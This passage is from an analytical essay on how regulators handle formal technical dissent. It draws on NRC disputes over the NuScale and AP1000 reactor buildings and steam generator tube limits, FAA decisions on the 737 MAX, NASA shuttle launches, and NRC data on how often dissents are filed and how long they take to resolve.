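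For element 4942, the staff did cite the concrete code. They wrote that NuScale had designed the reinforcing steel for the forces on individual elements and had also checked the wall as a whole according to sections 21.7.4 and 11.10. This answer is stronger than an appeal to custom because another structural engineer can read those sections and repeat the check. It still depends on the view that checking the whole wall is enough when one corner is overloaded.

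Ma had urged the NRC to test that view by asking the American Concrete Institute, the American Society of Civil Engineers, or the building departments of Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle. The question went instead to the office whose approval he had contested, and that office concluded that its approval had been correct.

### NuScale: what had to survive 1.67 times the earthquake

The rest of Ma's dissent concerned a number that the NRC had set decades earlier, when its commissioners approved using 1.67 times the design earthquake for a "margin-type assessment". NuScale's design earthquake has a peak ground acceleration of 0.5*g*, half the acceleration of gravity, so the stronger earthquake reaches about 0.84*g*.

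Ma took this to mean that engineers must model the building under the stronger earthquake and redesign it until it doesn't collapse. He defined seismic margin as the intensity at which a building collapses divided by the intensity it was designed for. In a laboratory test he cited, a concrete wall began to yield at 0.8*g* and collapsed at 1.6*g*, a margin of 2. He said the profession requires at least 1.5 for important buildings, and that engineers had shown a margin of 3 for the shield building of another reactor, the AP1000. NuScale had analysed its reactor building only for the design earthquake, so in his view its margin was unknown.

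The NRC applied the 1.67 margin to the plant as a whole and used probabilities to estimate it. For each important structure, analysts calculated the ground motion at which they could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure was no more than 5 per cent. They then put these results into a risk model of the whole plant. The lowest ground motions that the staff cited against Ma for the building's own parts were 0.88*g* for the crane and 0.92*g* for the exterior walls, both above 0.84*g*. Dorman accepted the method and rejected this part of the appeal.

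Ma replied that he did not dispute using the method for a whole plant. He objected to using it as evidence that one building would stand, and to having risk analysts answer what he considered a question for structural engineers. The staff responded that structural engineers had reviewed the underlying calculations.

The number 1.67 was in writing long before the dispute, and 0.88 is plainly larger than 0.84. The parties disagreed about what had to reach 0.84 and how to show that it did. The director who rejected Ma's dissent relied on the wording of the policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse in an Earthquake*, quoted her as saying that the policy did not require staff to verify "with 100 percent certainty" that the building would survive. That is a fair reading of a policy that refers to an assessment, but Ma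 had asked for the kind of analysis that engineers perform on university buildings and office towers, and that analysis doesn't provide certainty either.

Ma describes the number as a compromise. NRC staff had proposed 2.0, the nuclear industry had countered with 1.5, and the commissioners chose 1.67. This fits the view that a code records earlier expert judgement and some bargaining.

The case took almost 17 months from filing to appeal decision, and the staff's final answer took another three. The contested approval stood throughout. The NRC published *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) in the Federal Register the following January. No earthquake has tested the building, so the outcome can't show whether Ma was right about the walls.

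### The 737 MAX: rudder cables and cockpit alerts

An aircraft engine occasionally breaks apart and throws fragments through its casing. FAA regulations require manufacturers to take design precautions to minimise the danger when this happens. FAA specialists reviewing Boeing's 737 MAX worried that fragments could cut the rudder cables, and concluded that the design did not comply. FAA managers overruled them and accepted Boeing's position.

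The US House Transportation Committee investigated the 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Neither crash involved the rudder cables. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) says the committee found a wider pattern in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The claim about motive comes from one party's investigators, because the committee's majority staff wrote the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But other evidence supports it, including an FAA survey of its aviation safety staff in which many respondents believed that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

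The specialists had a regulation to cite and lost anyway. A manager with signing authority can approve a decision that contradicts a written requirement, and unless someone above or outside the agency enforces the requirement, the dissenter has no way to win by citing it. The adjudicator failed in this case, and a more detailed code would not have prevented that.

The managers may also have had an argument for their decision, because "minimise" is much less precise than "6 millimetres" and leaves open how much protection is enough, and at what cost. A manager who overrules a specialist on how to apply such a word has not necessarily ignored the rule.

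Boeing's cockpit alerts are a clearer example, because Boeing's staff agreed that the design failed the current rule. New versions of an old aircraft must normally meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. In July 2012 the FAA found that the 737 MAX differed enough from its predecessor for current regulations to apply. One of these required an alerting system that reaches pilots through at least two senses and suppresses unnecessary warnings. In practice this meant installing a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. A Boeing presentation from June 2012, which the House Transportation Committee obtained, stated that the 737's existing alerts "won't comply with latest regulation".

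Boeing asked for an exception because there was no dispute about compliance to settle. The rules allow exceptions on grounds that include impracticality. In the presentation, Boeing proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety, and asked its finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". It also sought support from its authorised representatives, employees who are supposed to look after the FAA's interests inside the company. In 2014 the FAA said it might disagree with Boeing about the reasons for some exceptions, but it eventually accepted the argument that compliance would be too costly and impractical. Some experts think the missing system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

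As with NASA's waivers, the written requirement meant Boeing had to ask for permission, but the decision then depended on a forecast of how much the system would improve safety.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed how the FAA had applied the rule on modified aircraft to the flight controls. It found that the process "was followed" and had worked for individual changes, but had not properly addressed how the changes acted together or how pilots would respond to them.

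A written requirement also doesn't help reviewers dissent from a design change they don't know about. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, without telling the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots and engineers knew of the change because it affected their flight tests, but they did not tell the oversight office, which learned of it only after the first crash.

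### How much judgement a compliance finding contains

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators certify aircraft, argues that judgement of this kind is built into certification. He points to tests in which manufacturers fire dead birds into a running engine to show that it can survive a bird strike. Somebody has to choose the size and number of birds, their speed, and where they hit, and then decide whether the result represents what happens in flight. A regulator can write rules for those choices, but engineers have to interpret the rules, and at some point they have to decide without written instructions.

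The FAA does not have enough people, or enough knowledge of each new design, to repeat all these judgements itself. So it relies on the manufacturer's engineers, and in Downer's account it assesses whether the engineers are trustworthy more than whether the aircraft is sound. A certificate of compliance would then record whom the regulator trusted. If he is right, aviation still has the problem of relying on experts even with a written code, but the reliance is harder to see.

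The 737 MAX record supports much of this. In February 2016, one of Boeing's authorised representatives complained in an email that some groups in the company sent the FAA detailed test plans and others sent none. The representative wrote that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)". A compliance finding made under those conditions depends heavily on trust.

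The written requirement for the Boeing 787's batteries predated the dispute, but it depended on the FAA's judgement about a new technology. No existing regulation covered the aircraft's lithium batteries, so in 2007 the FAA wrote nine special conditions for them. Boeing's chief engineer on the aircraft later described the battery's certification as "very rigorous". In January 2013, little more than a year after the 787 entered service, batteries on two aircraft produced fire and smoke within weeks of each other, and the FAA grounded the fleet. The House Transportation Committee quotes the FAA official in charge of the certification as saying that his staff had known the hazards and written the best standards they could with the knowledge of the time.

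The best reply to Downer is that finding a breach can take far less judgement than certifying that a design is sound, so the judgement involved in certification does not make every finding equally open to dispute. An engineer certifying an aircraft has to be satisfied about thousands of details, many of which depend on tests that only resemble real flight, while a dissenter needs to show only one violation. Boeing's staff could see that the old cockpit alerts failed the new rule without settling what makes a test representative, and the Cooper panel needed only the text of Criterion XVI to look for a duty to monitor trends.

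This reply is persuasive for narrow allegations, and it suggests that codes help dissenters more than they help those who must certify a whole design. But it depends on the requirement specifying how to check compliance as well as the limit. Ma had definite figures for the strength of element 4942 and the load on it, but he could not prove a violation because the code did not say how much of the wall to measure.

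## Cases in which no requirement settled the matter

John Ma's NuScale dispute began with a code that both sides accepted, but ten years earlier he had contested a reactor building for which no American code existed. Before that, another NRC employee, Joram Hopenfeld, had contested a safety limit that the agency had only recently written. In both cases the adjudicators had to judge a danger that no written requirement settled. Anyone who rules on a disputed hazard from an AI system must do the same.

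When no requirement settled the matter, formal dissent processes did better than they would be expected to if they needed a written technical standard. They separated strong claims from weak ones, mainly by checking the agency's reasoning against test data. They had much more trouble determining how dangerous the equipment was, and the result depended heavily on which side had to prove its case.

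### A limit that no instrument could check

A pressurised water reactor pumps its radioactive coolant through thin metal tubes in a steam generator, where the heat boils clean water on the other side. These tubes make up more than half of the surface that holds the coolant in. Coolant that escapes through a broken tube can bypass the containment building and leave the plant through the steam system. The NRC's *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria*, a 2001 report on Hopenfeld's dissent, lists eleven tube ruptures worldwide between 1975 and 2000.

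Under a long-standing rule, American plants repaired a tube or took it out of service once its wall had thinned by more than 40 per cent. Engineers wrote that rule when corrosion wore the tubes away evenly. Changes in water chemistry largely stopped the even wear, but narrow, jagged cracks appeared instead. Inspectors look for cracks by inducing electric currents in the metal and measuring the voltage of the returning signal. This method finds most cracks deeper than about a fifth of the wall, but it can't reliably show whether a crack has passed 40 per cent, because cracks of the same depth produce a wide range of voltages.

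The old requirement was still definite, but nobody could tell whether a cracked tube met it. It was as if the code for the invented vessel required 6 millimetres of weld and the only gauge couldn't distinguish 5 from 7.

In August 1995 the NRC approved a different limit for cracks where the tubes pass through support plates in certain Westinghouse steam generators. A plant could leave a tube in service if the signal was below 1 volt for a ¾-inch tube or 2 volts for a ⅞-inch tube, which any inspector could check. Because voltage does not measure danger, plants also had to use the signals to estimate how much the tubes might leak and how likely they were to burst before the next inspection. The NRC staff acknowledged that some tubes with deeper cracks than they would like might stay in service for another operating cycle.

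Hopenfeld thought the analysis behind the new limit was inadequate. He questioned how well inspectors could find and size cracks, how the staff predicted leaks and bursts, what would happen to the tubes in an accident, and how much radioactivity would escape. A voltage reading could not settle the dispute because he was questioning what the voltage proved.

The argument lasted years. Records that the NRC (2024) later released show that a professional opinion on an interim version of the voltage criteria was circulating by August 1994, though the index does not name its author. In July 2000 the Executive Director for Operations, who had to resolve Hopenfeld's dissent, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to examine it.

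### How the panel sorted Hopenfeld's claims

The committee set up a panel of four of its own members and a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assisted by three outside consultants. During one week in October 2000, the panel discussed the technical literature, heard from Hopenfeld for one day and the staff for two, and then its members compared what they had learned. The panel finished its report in February 2001.

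The panel ruled on each part of the dissent separately and rejected several of Hopenfeld's main points. It found the 1-volt and 2-volt thresholds conservative and saw no fault with the general idea of a voltage limit. It found no sign that mixing data from laboratory specimens with data from tubes removed from plants had made the predictions too optimistic. It thought the early research made it unlikely that a jet of water from one cracked tube would cut through its neighbour, but it wanted the research finished.

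Hopenfeld did better on what would happen if a main steam pipe broke. Pressure would drop suddenly on one side of the tubes, which might make them bend and shake. He suggested that this could damage several at once. The panel found that bending would create conditions outside those covered by the staff's analyses and experiments, and that the staff had no technically defensible way to judge how far the damage might spread. The staff also didn't understand well enough how moving support plates might damage the tubes or reopen cracks that corrosion had plugged.

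The panel was just as critical of the staff's work on severe accidents in which the reactor core melts while the coolant system is still under pressure. Hot gas would then circulate through the steam generators and might break the tubes before any other part failed. The staff's assumptions about how this gas would mix with cooler gas were optimistic, and no applicable experiment supported them. But the panel noted that this uncertainty existed under any repair limit, and it could not calculate how much risk the voltage limit added compared with the 40 per cent rule.

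The panel could make these findings without knowing whether a tube would burst. It repeatedly asked whether the staff's position was "technically defensible", a question competent outsiders can often answer by comparing a claim with the data cited for it. The NRC's dissent procedure does not prescribe this test. When the panel applied it, it put the burden of proof on the staff, so Hopenfeld could win a point by showing that an analysis was missing or wrong.

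### The iodine factor

The dispute over radioactive iodine shows how the panel could check a disputed hazard without a code. Leaky fuel rods release iodine into the coolant slowly during normal operation and much faster after a sudden shutdown or loss of pressure. Safety analysts model this surge by multiplying the normal release rate by a "spiking factor". The staff used a spiking factor of 500 for every plant. Hopenfeld said the factor depended on how much iodine was in the coolant before the surge.

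The panel took 58 published data points, multiplied them by three to allow for the peak of the surge, and fitted a line:

log₁₀(*SF*) = 1.266 − 0.891 log₁₀(*C*)

*SF* is the spiking factor and *C* is the initial iodine concentration in microcuries per gram. The minus sign means that cleaner coolant has a larger factor. With a margin for statistical error, the line gives a factor of 28 at the usual permitted limit of 1.0, 169 at 0.1, and 1,630 at 0.01. The staff's factor of 500 was therefore very cautious for a plant at the usual limit but too low for a plant below about 0.03.

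This matters if a plant adopts a stricter iodine limit and claims credit for it. If the amount released is proportional to the concentration times the factor, cutting the iodine concentration from 1.0 to 0.01 reduces the predicted release a hundredfold with a constant factor of 500. With the panel's figures, the predicted release falls by only about 40 per cent.

The panel accepted only part of Hopenfeld's view. A larger set of data, of uncertain origin, gave a weaker relationship, with factors of 135, 281 and 628 at the same three concentrations. The panel also warned that anyone who extended such a line too far could predict the release of more iodine than the leaky rods contained. It preferred a model based on the physics of the fuel, but agreed with Hopenfeld that a constant factor didn't fit the data. The staff had claimed that the factor was about 15 times too high and so left room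 for the effects of a steam-pipe break. The panel rejected that claim because it depended on ignoring the relationship Hopenfeld had pointed out.

A dissenter could hardly hope for a better result than this on a technical point that no rule covered. Experts disagreed, and a plot of the data suggested that the agency's number was wrong. Reactors had shut down often enough to supply that data. Nobody had a similar record of core meltdowns under pressure, so the panel could say only that the staff had not proved their case about them.

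### What changed for the tubes

The voltage limits stayed in force. The panel considered them conservative enough as an interim measure but told the staff to quickly study the effects of sudden depressurisation. The full committee endorsed the findings in a letter signed by Powers, who had chaired the panel. The staff wrote an action plan, which the committee reviewed in October 2001 (NRC, 2001). Apostolakis, the committee's chairman, had described the agency's early response as appropriate.

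The severe-accident question took longer. The NRC's *Resolution of Certain Items Identified by the ACRS in NUREG-1740* (2004) shows that in November 2004, more than nine years after the NRC had approved the limits, the committee was still commenting on "ongoing studies" of how the tubes would behave.

A tube ruptured at Indian Point in New York in February 2000, during the dispute, but the rupture is little evidence of who was right. The crack started on the inside of the tube, in the bend at the top, whereas the voltage limits covered cracks at the support plates.

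### A wall with no American code

The shield building of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor protects the plant from earthquakes and debris thrown by tornadoes. It also guides cooling air around the steel containment vessel and carries nearly 7 million pounds of emergency cooling water on its roof. Westinghouse proposed to build most of its cylindrical wall as a three-foot-thick sandwich of concrete between two steel plates. No American nuclear plant had used such a wall for this purpose. Japan had codes for some applications, but the United States had none, according to *Report on the Final Safety Evaluation Report Associated with the Amendment*, the advisory committee's letter on the design (Abdel-Khalik, 2010).

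In October 2009 the NRC staff told Westinghouse that its first design was inadequate, partly because nothing tied the wall's two steel plates together. Westinghouse added tie bars and thickened the plates. It spaced the bars at about a sixth of the wall's thickness near connections and in other highly stressed areas, which made up about 40 per cent of the wall, and at about half the thickness everywhere else.

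Westinghouse and the NRC agreed in advance how to test the two versions and what would count as a pass. The main criterion was ductility, the ability to bend a long way before breaking. Engineers measure it by dividing how far a piece has moved at failure by how far it had moved when the steel began to yield. Ma, the lead reviewer, said the required ratio was 3. The closely tied version passed. One specimen of the sparsely tied version snapped before the test was complete.

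In September 2010 Westinghouse argued that the sparsely tied wall did not need to be ductile because the forces there would be low. The staff accepted this, but Ma refused to sign the safety evaluation. *Redacted Version of the non-concurrence package* (Ma, 2010) contains his objection, the staff's reply, and the manager's decision.

For a short time, this dispute had something close to a codified standard, because the two sides had written down a criterion before the test and a third party could have checked the result. But the agreement had no legal force, and the agency could accept another argument once the wall failed. A company or regulator that writes its own criterion can usually drop it in the same way.

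### Strength or toughness

Ma largely argued that the design did not comply with existing requirements. He said that the American Concrete Institute's code prohibits brittle failure, that the NRC endorses the code, and that an NRC regulation requires quality standards to match a structure's importance. The staff replied that the code was written for ordinary reinforced concrete and was not legally binding, so Westinghouse could use another method if it showed an acceptable level of safety. Both sides agreed that no design code directly covered the wall.

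Ma and the staff also disagreed about the code's purpose. The staff said it requires ductility only where designers expect parts of a building to yield and absorb energy. Westinghouse had designed the shield building not to yield in the design earthquake. Ma answered that buildings need ductility in case their designers are wrong. He compared the sparsely tied wall to a glass cup, which is strong and stiff but shatters when hit hard enough.

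Abdel-Khalik's committee accepted the principle that an important structure should bend rather than snap under an unexpectedly large load, but thought it applied to the building as a whole. Ma wanted every section to meet it. Calculations showed that the closely tied sections would yield first and that the sparsely tied ones could withstand about five times the shear force expected in the design earthquake, and typically ten times. Ten years later, at NuScale, Ma again argued about whether engineers should judge a wall by its parts or as a whole.

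Westinghouse relied on computer models to argue that forces in the sparsely tied sections were low, and those models were also in dispute. Ma pointed out that the building was irregularly shaped and that nobody had tested some of its connections. He attached a May 2010 review in which specialists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had "no confidence" in the quality checks on one set of calculations. By December the NRC's research office had concluded that the models matched laboratory tests well enough. A fivefold margin also leaves room for large errors, as long as the models don't leave out a way the wall could fail.

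Thomas Bergman, the manager who ruled on the objection, used this margin to justify the approval. He wrote that "absent specific information that the results are materially inaccurate" he had no basis for rejecting the company's approach. This put the burden of proof on Ma, whereas Hopenfeld's panel had put it on the staff. Ma could show that the analysis was uncertain, but to win he had to show that it was wrong by a large amount, and most of what he needed to prove this had not been tested.

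### Experts asked different questions

Outside experts' advice took the place of a code as much as the tests did, but the two sides reported that advice differently. According to Ma, two NRC consultants on earthquake design recommended replacing the sparsely tied wall. The staff reported that two leading consultants had found nothing in the concrete codes that required ductility there. Abdel-Khalik wrote that all four consultants hired by the research office thought the margin was sufficient, as did another expert hired by the committee.

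These statements are compatible, because an engineer can prefer a tougher wall, find no rule that requires one, and still think the weaker wall is safe enough. Whoever chooses the question can therefore influence which side the experts seem to support. Structured methods of consulting experts are meant to reduce this problem.

One of the consultants, Frank Vecchio, wrote in July 2010 that no country had a generally accepted criterion for adequate ductility, and he offered his own. The wall should be able to move three times as far as its yield point, and do so three times, while losing no more than 20 per cent of its strength. Evidently, an expert can set a checkable criterion before a code committee does. But another expert could have chosen a different one, and Vecchio himself described a stricter proposal from New Zealand.

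Some smaller points were easier to settle but didn't decide the dispute. Ma had compared the sparsely tied wall with a reinforced concrete specimen that performed much better. The staff replied that the concrete specimen had more reinforcement and a helpful load pressing down on it, and that the calculated strengths were about equal after allowing for both. Ma also noticed that Westinghouse had used the wrong method to account for accidental twisting. The staff agreed that the method was "not fully consistent" with NRC guidance but used engineering judgement to excuse the departure, saying that twisting hardly mattered in such a symmetrical building.

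Ma dated his objection 27 September 2010, and by 3 December the NRC had prepared the complete package for release. Bergman approved the design and recorded that the non-concurrence "remains in place". He credited Ma and other staff with earlier changes, including the tie bars, that had made the building safer, and regretted that they couldn't agree it "has improved enough".

No known earthquake has tested Ma's objection. At a public meeting on the new walls in 2013, somebody asked how similar Japanese structures had performed in the great earthquake of 2011 and was told that nobody had reported problems, according to the NRC's *Summary Report* (2013). This is mildly reassuring, but those walls may have had different ties and borne different forces. Ma was not alone in wanting more evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, required Westinghouse to provide further justification for the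 shield building wall before it would accept the design.

### Shuttle launches and the meaning of a safe flight

Managers of a space launch may have only hours to settle such a dispute. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal in the cold. They had seen damaged seals after earlier flights but could not say exactly how temperature affected the risk. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

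Before the Challenger launch, engineers had in effect been asked to prove that it was unsafe, and they couldn't do that in an evening. Nobody could have proved that it was safe either. A rule against launching in colder weather than the boosters had flown in before, unless someone showed it was safe, would have kept the shuttle on the ground even with the technical question unresolved. NASA later cited Challenger and the refusal to obtain images of Columbia's damage in orbit as reasons it needed a formal dissent process.

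In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety recorded "no-go" for the shuttle flight STS-121 because they were worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia's last flight. Their objections reached the Administrator, Michael Griffin, who accepted the risk and decided to launch. If foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. This fallback made the crew's survival depend less on how likely the foam was to come off, but that question remained unsettled. The shuttle flew in July and landed safely.

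It is tempting to conclude that Griffin was right about the foam. But people who object to a launch rarely claim that it will probably fail. Suppose the dissenters put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 50, the Administrator puts it at 1 in 500, and an outsider thinks either is equally likely to be right. The dissenters expected a safe flight with a probability of 98 per cent, and the Administrator with 99.8 per cent. After a safe landing, the outsider should think the dissenters have a

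0.98 / (0.98 + 0.998) = 49.5 per cent

chance of being right, barely less than before. It would take about 120 safe flights under the same conditions to bring this below 10 per cent. One loss would raise it to 91 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the same imbalance arises whenever both sides expect an accident to be unlikely. Years without a collapsed shield building provide almost no evidence about Ma's wall, because he was worried about rare earthquakes and impacts. Smaller events, such as the iodine surges, provide much more useful data because they happen more often than disasters.

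### Neither noise nor veto

The NRC disputes stayed substantive. Hopenfeld's panel wrote that he had raised "substantive technical issues" and could distinguish his good arguments from his weak ones. Bergman and the advisory committee gave detailed answers to Ma. Neither man got a veto, since the voltage limits stayed in force and the NRC staff accepted the shield building. On STS-121, even two of NASA's most senior technical officials could not stop a launch that the Administrator was willing to approve.

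The more common drawback was that agencies turned part of a dispute into a research programme and left the contested position in place. This can be a sensible compromise if the danger is small and the research gets done, but it can also let an agency acknowledge a problem for years without having to change anything.

A third NRC case also ended with follow-up work, though its file index gives only dates and titles. The dissent concerned how the agency should close Generic Safety Issue 191, about whether debris from a broken pipe could block the flow of emergency cooling water. According to the NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010), an employee filed the dissent in October 2008, and the office director decided it in May 2009 and assigned tasks to the staff in June. The appeal ended that November, more than 13 months after the filing.

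These cases weaken the claim that adjudicators need a written standard, but they don't show that adjudicators don't need evidence. Hopenfeld's panel reached its firmest conclusions where data existed and largely avoided estimating the danger without it. Both nuclear disputes also went before a standing committee of outside specialists with time to read the calculations. The Challenger engineers had neither the time nor an independent body to appeal to.

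### Codes written afterwards

A code for steel-and-concrete walls followed Ma's dissent, but the dissent did not prompt the work on it. According to Bhardwaj, Varma and Al-Shawaf (2016), in *Nuclear Design Development*, the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) had set up a group to look into design rules in 2006, four years before he objected. The lack of an American code was making it harder for companies to use the walls.

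The dispute may still have strengthened the case for finishing the code. Abdel-Khalik's committee remarked on how much analysis the shield building had required and recommended a consensus code if such walls became more common. In November 2013 the NRC was still reviewing the walls case by case. AISC published the rules in 2015 (Bhardwaj, *Nuclear Option*, 2017), and the NRC endorsed a later edition, with some exceptions, in September 2021. AISC (2025) has since announced another edition, with updated requirements for the walls.

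The code did not clearly adopt Ma's position. At the 2013 meeting, one of its developers said nuclear facilities had no specific ductility target because designers expected the walls to remain essentially elastic in the design earthquake. The NRC staff had made the same argument against Ma in 2010. But the NRC also expected the code to prevent non-ductile failures. The published rules cover both ties that yield and ties that don't, and treat them differently (Bhardwaj, Varma and Malushte, 2017, *Minimum Requirements and Section Detailing Provisions for Steel-Plate Composite (SC) Walls*).

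The draft code also let engineers average the forces over a region twice as wide as the wall is thick. This appears to be the rule that Ma and the NRC staff later argued over in the NuScale dispute.

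## How often staff dissent, how long it takes and who prevails

NRC staff formally contest very few of the agency's decisions. In March 2026 Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use its two formal dissent processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. If a dissent process without a technical standard attracted many claims that nobody could check, the number should be much higher. The NRC has kept poor records of how dissenters' cases ended, so it is harder to find out how many of them were right.

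### Ten filings a year

Older counts are similar. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) reports that an internal panel looked for every case since 1994 and found 47 files, about six a year. Eight were probably second rounds of earlier disputes, because staff then had to file a "differing professional view" and lose before they could file a differing professional opinion (DPO). Charts in the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, later slides for staff, have scales that stop at 10 DPOs and 25 non-concurrences a year. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, puts the number of DPOs at fewer than a dozen a year. He adds that the NRC numbers them in sequence, so the Cooper dissent, DPO-2017-010, was the tenth of 2017.

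Lochbaum (2015) reports in *Chillin' at the NRC* that nearly 3,000 NRC employees answered a staff survey in 2012. Ten filings a year is about one for every 300 employees.

These counts are approximate. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC’s Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) concluded that the agency had no accurate list of DPOs. One headquarters office could not account for any files from before 1998. Managers had also sometimes put a disagreement through the process without the employee asking for it.

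The counts also leave out disagreements that colleagues settled by talking. In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal review of both processes, Harrison (2018) called the number of these disagreements "not measurable". The people he interviewed widely agreed that filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so the total does not show whether the processes work.

These figures also show little sign that dissent gives staff the power to stop decisions. Of the two processes, only a non-concurrence normally holds up a document, and this affects only a few documents a year. The NRC has historically taken 59 business days, or about twelve weeks, to deal with a non-concurrence, which is a real burden on whoever is waiting for the document. Managers also complained to the 2002 panel that reviewing dissents forced them to put off work that mattered more to safety.

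### Who prevails

The 2002 panel came closest to counting successful dissents. Its members, senior managers and one union representative, looked for employees whose dissents had helped the agency or public safety but had gone unrewarded. They picked out 16 of the 47 files, then decided that three were not significant enough and that six of the dissenters had already been adequately recognized. They recommended awards for two of the remaining seven, because their dissents had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions", and letters of commendation for the other five.

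The panel therefore thought that 13 of the 47 files, or 28 per cent, contained a significant contribution. This is a different measure from the share of dissents that adjudicators upheld, because a dissenter can lose the argument and still expose a weakness, as Hopenfeld did with the steam generator tubes, and one who wins a small point may not deserve an award. It is still evidence that dissents carry information. If they carried none, more than a quarter of uncontested decisions would also contain something equally worth finding. That seems unlikely for an agency that makes thousands of decisions a year, unless the panel was much too generous.

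Dissenters were less positive. The Inspector General's auditors interviewed 27 of them in 2000, and only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issues. Of the 21 who had an opinion on the programme's effectiveness, 11 said it was not effective. Yet 18 of the 27 would use it again, and only three said they never would.

In one of the auditors' cases, a panel whose members reported to a director who disagreed with the dissenter rejected the dissent. A second panel, whose members did not report to that director, reversed the decision. This supports the view that an independent adjudicator can achieve some of what a written standard is expected to achieve, although one reversal doesn't prove that the second panel was right. In another case, a panel rejected the technical argument but found flaws in the programme under dispute. The office director accepted the panel's recommendations,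 but the division director responsible for carrying them out ignored them.

The NRC has not measured success by the share of dissenters who win. In his reply to the audit, the executive director for operations wrote that the process "is about disclosure, not about consensus". Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer. Harrison still recommended tracking which dissents "made a positive difference".

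The tracking systems Harrison examined had data that could be used to confirm complaints about delay, but none on the other complaints. So we can't tell from them whether dissenters do better in compliance disputes than in hazard disputes, which would be the most useful comparison for testing whether a written standard is needed. Harrison looked at the drug company Pfizer, whose process focuses on compliance, and considered confining the NRC's processes to compliance. He rejected the idea because the NRC's processes are "necessarily broader than compliance".

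### Targets that the NRC kept missing

In 2000 the NRC gave itself 49 calendar days to decide a differing professional view. Auditors checked four regional and three headquarters offices, and only one, a regional office, met the milestones. Over five years, the offices' average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. At headquarters, panels delivered 11 per cent of their reports within the 30 days allowed.

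The second stage, the DPO, took longer. DPOs averaged about 200 days, but the auditors had left out two extreme cases. One had been open for six years, and including it would have raised the average to almost 700 days. The other had taken five years, three of them between the panel's findings in 1991 and the decision in 1994. With both included, the average was over 900 days. With so few cases, one or two long disputes can raise the average sharply, and those may be the disputes that had no written answer to consult.

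The 2002 panel also found more ordinary causes of delay. Offices were slow to transfer cases to one another, reviewers gave the work low priority, and disputes grew as dissenters or panel members added new issues. Managers also told the panel that 49 days was too short for a complex case. The panel recommended merging the two stages and closing every case within 120 calendar days, with rare exceptions. By 2023 the target was 135 business days, or about six months. King acknowledged in 2026 that the agency had not always met even that target.

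### The March 2026 revision

The NRC has cut its target for a DPO to between 11 and 21 business days, and its new target for a non-concurrence is 11 to 15. Both are shorter than the 49 calendar days (35 business days) that most offices failed to meet in the 1990s.

King expects to save the time in three ways. A new screening tool ranks each dissent by safety significance, and the agency puts more resources into those that rank higher. Staff check whether the NRC has already addressed the issue and, if so, do not review it again. People assigned to a dissent now work only on that until they finish, whereas they used to fit it around their normal jobs.

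The NRC tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, 87 per cent less than the historical 59. This shows that the agency can answer some dissents quickly, but two cases is a very small sample, and neither was a DPO, which has traditionally required a panel.

There is a good argument for matching the effort spent on a dissent to its safety significance. King said that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant", and reviewers who spend months on a minor issue aren't available for a serious one. A quick answer also helps a dissenter who is right, because the contested position stands until the dispute is resolved. The ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear licensing, required the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to its safety significance, and an executive order pushed the agency to be more efficient in general.

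In 2018, before the current political pressure, Harrison proposed letting an official settle a repeated issue without a panel, or use a smaller panel for a simple one. His proposal would have kept entry to the process as open as before and still allowed the dissenter to appeal. Former NRC officials made a similar case at a workshop in June 2025. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025), a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster reactor licensing, recommends scaling the response to safety significance and creating ways to resolve disputes without escalating them. Going by the former jobs listed in the report, the participants included five commissioners and four executive directors, but only one engineer. This could have affected the emphasis, since Harrison found that officials who decide dissents mostly complain about the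 effort involved, while dissenters mostly complain that the processes don't work.

Screening is difficult because the two sides may disagree about safety significance itself. If the engineer who fears the cleaning fluid filed a dissent, she would rate it as urgent, while the two metallurgists who think the reaction is impossible would rate it as insignificant. A screener who asks how likely the danger is would have to settle the dispute in a few days just to decide how thoroughly it should be investigated. He could avoid this by asking how bad the consequences would be if she were right. A brittle pressure vessel would then rank high and a disagreement about administrative support would rank low, whoever had the better argument. Staff could still exaggerate the consequences, but it is easier to check whether a vessel contains something dangerous than whether an untested reaction will occur.

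A low ranking also doesn't mean a dissent is wrong. The Cooper dissent was a complaint that the NRC had been too strict, so its safety significance was presumably small, but the panel upheld most of it.

The short deadline could have a similar effect. A panel could probably have compared the Cooper findings with the regulations in 21 business days, but Hopenfeld's panel and the first NuScale panel each took about seven months from the request to the finished report. If the new limits are firm, they will suit disputes with a written answer better than disputes that need new calculations. The process could then depend more on written standards, even though nobody changed the grounds for deciding a dissent.

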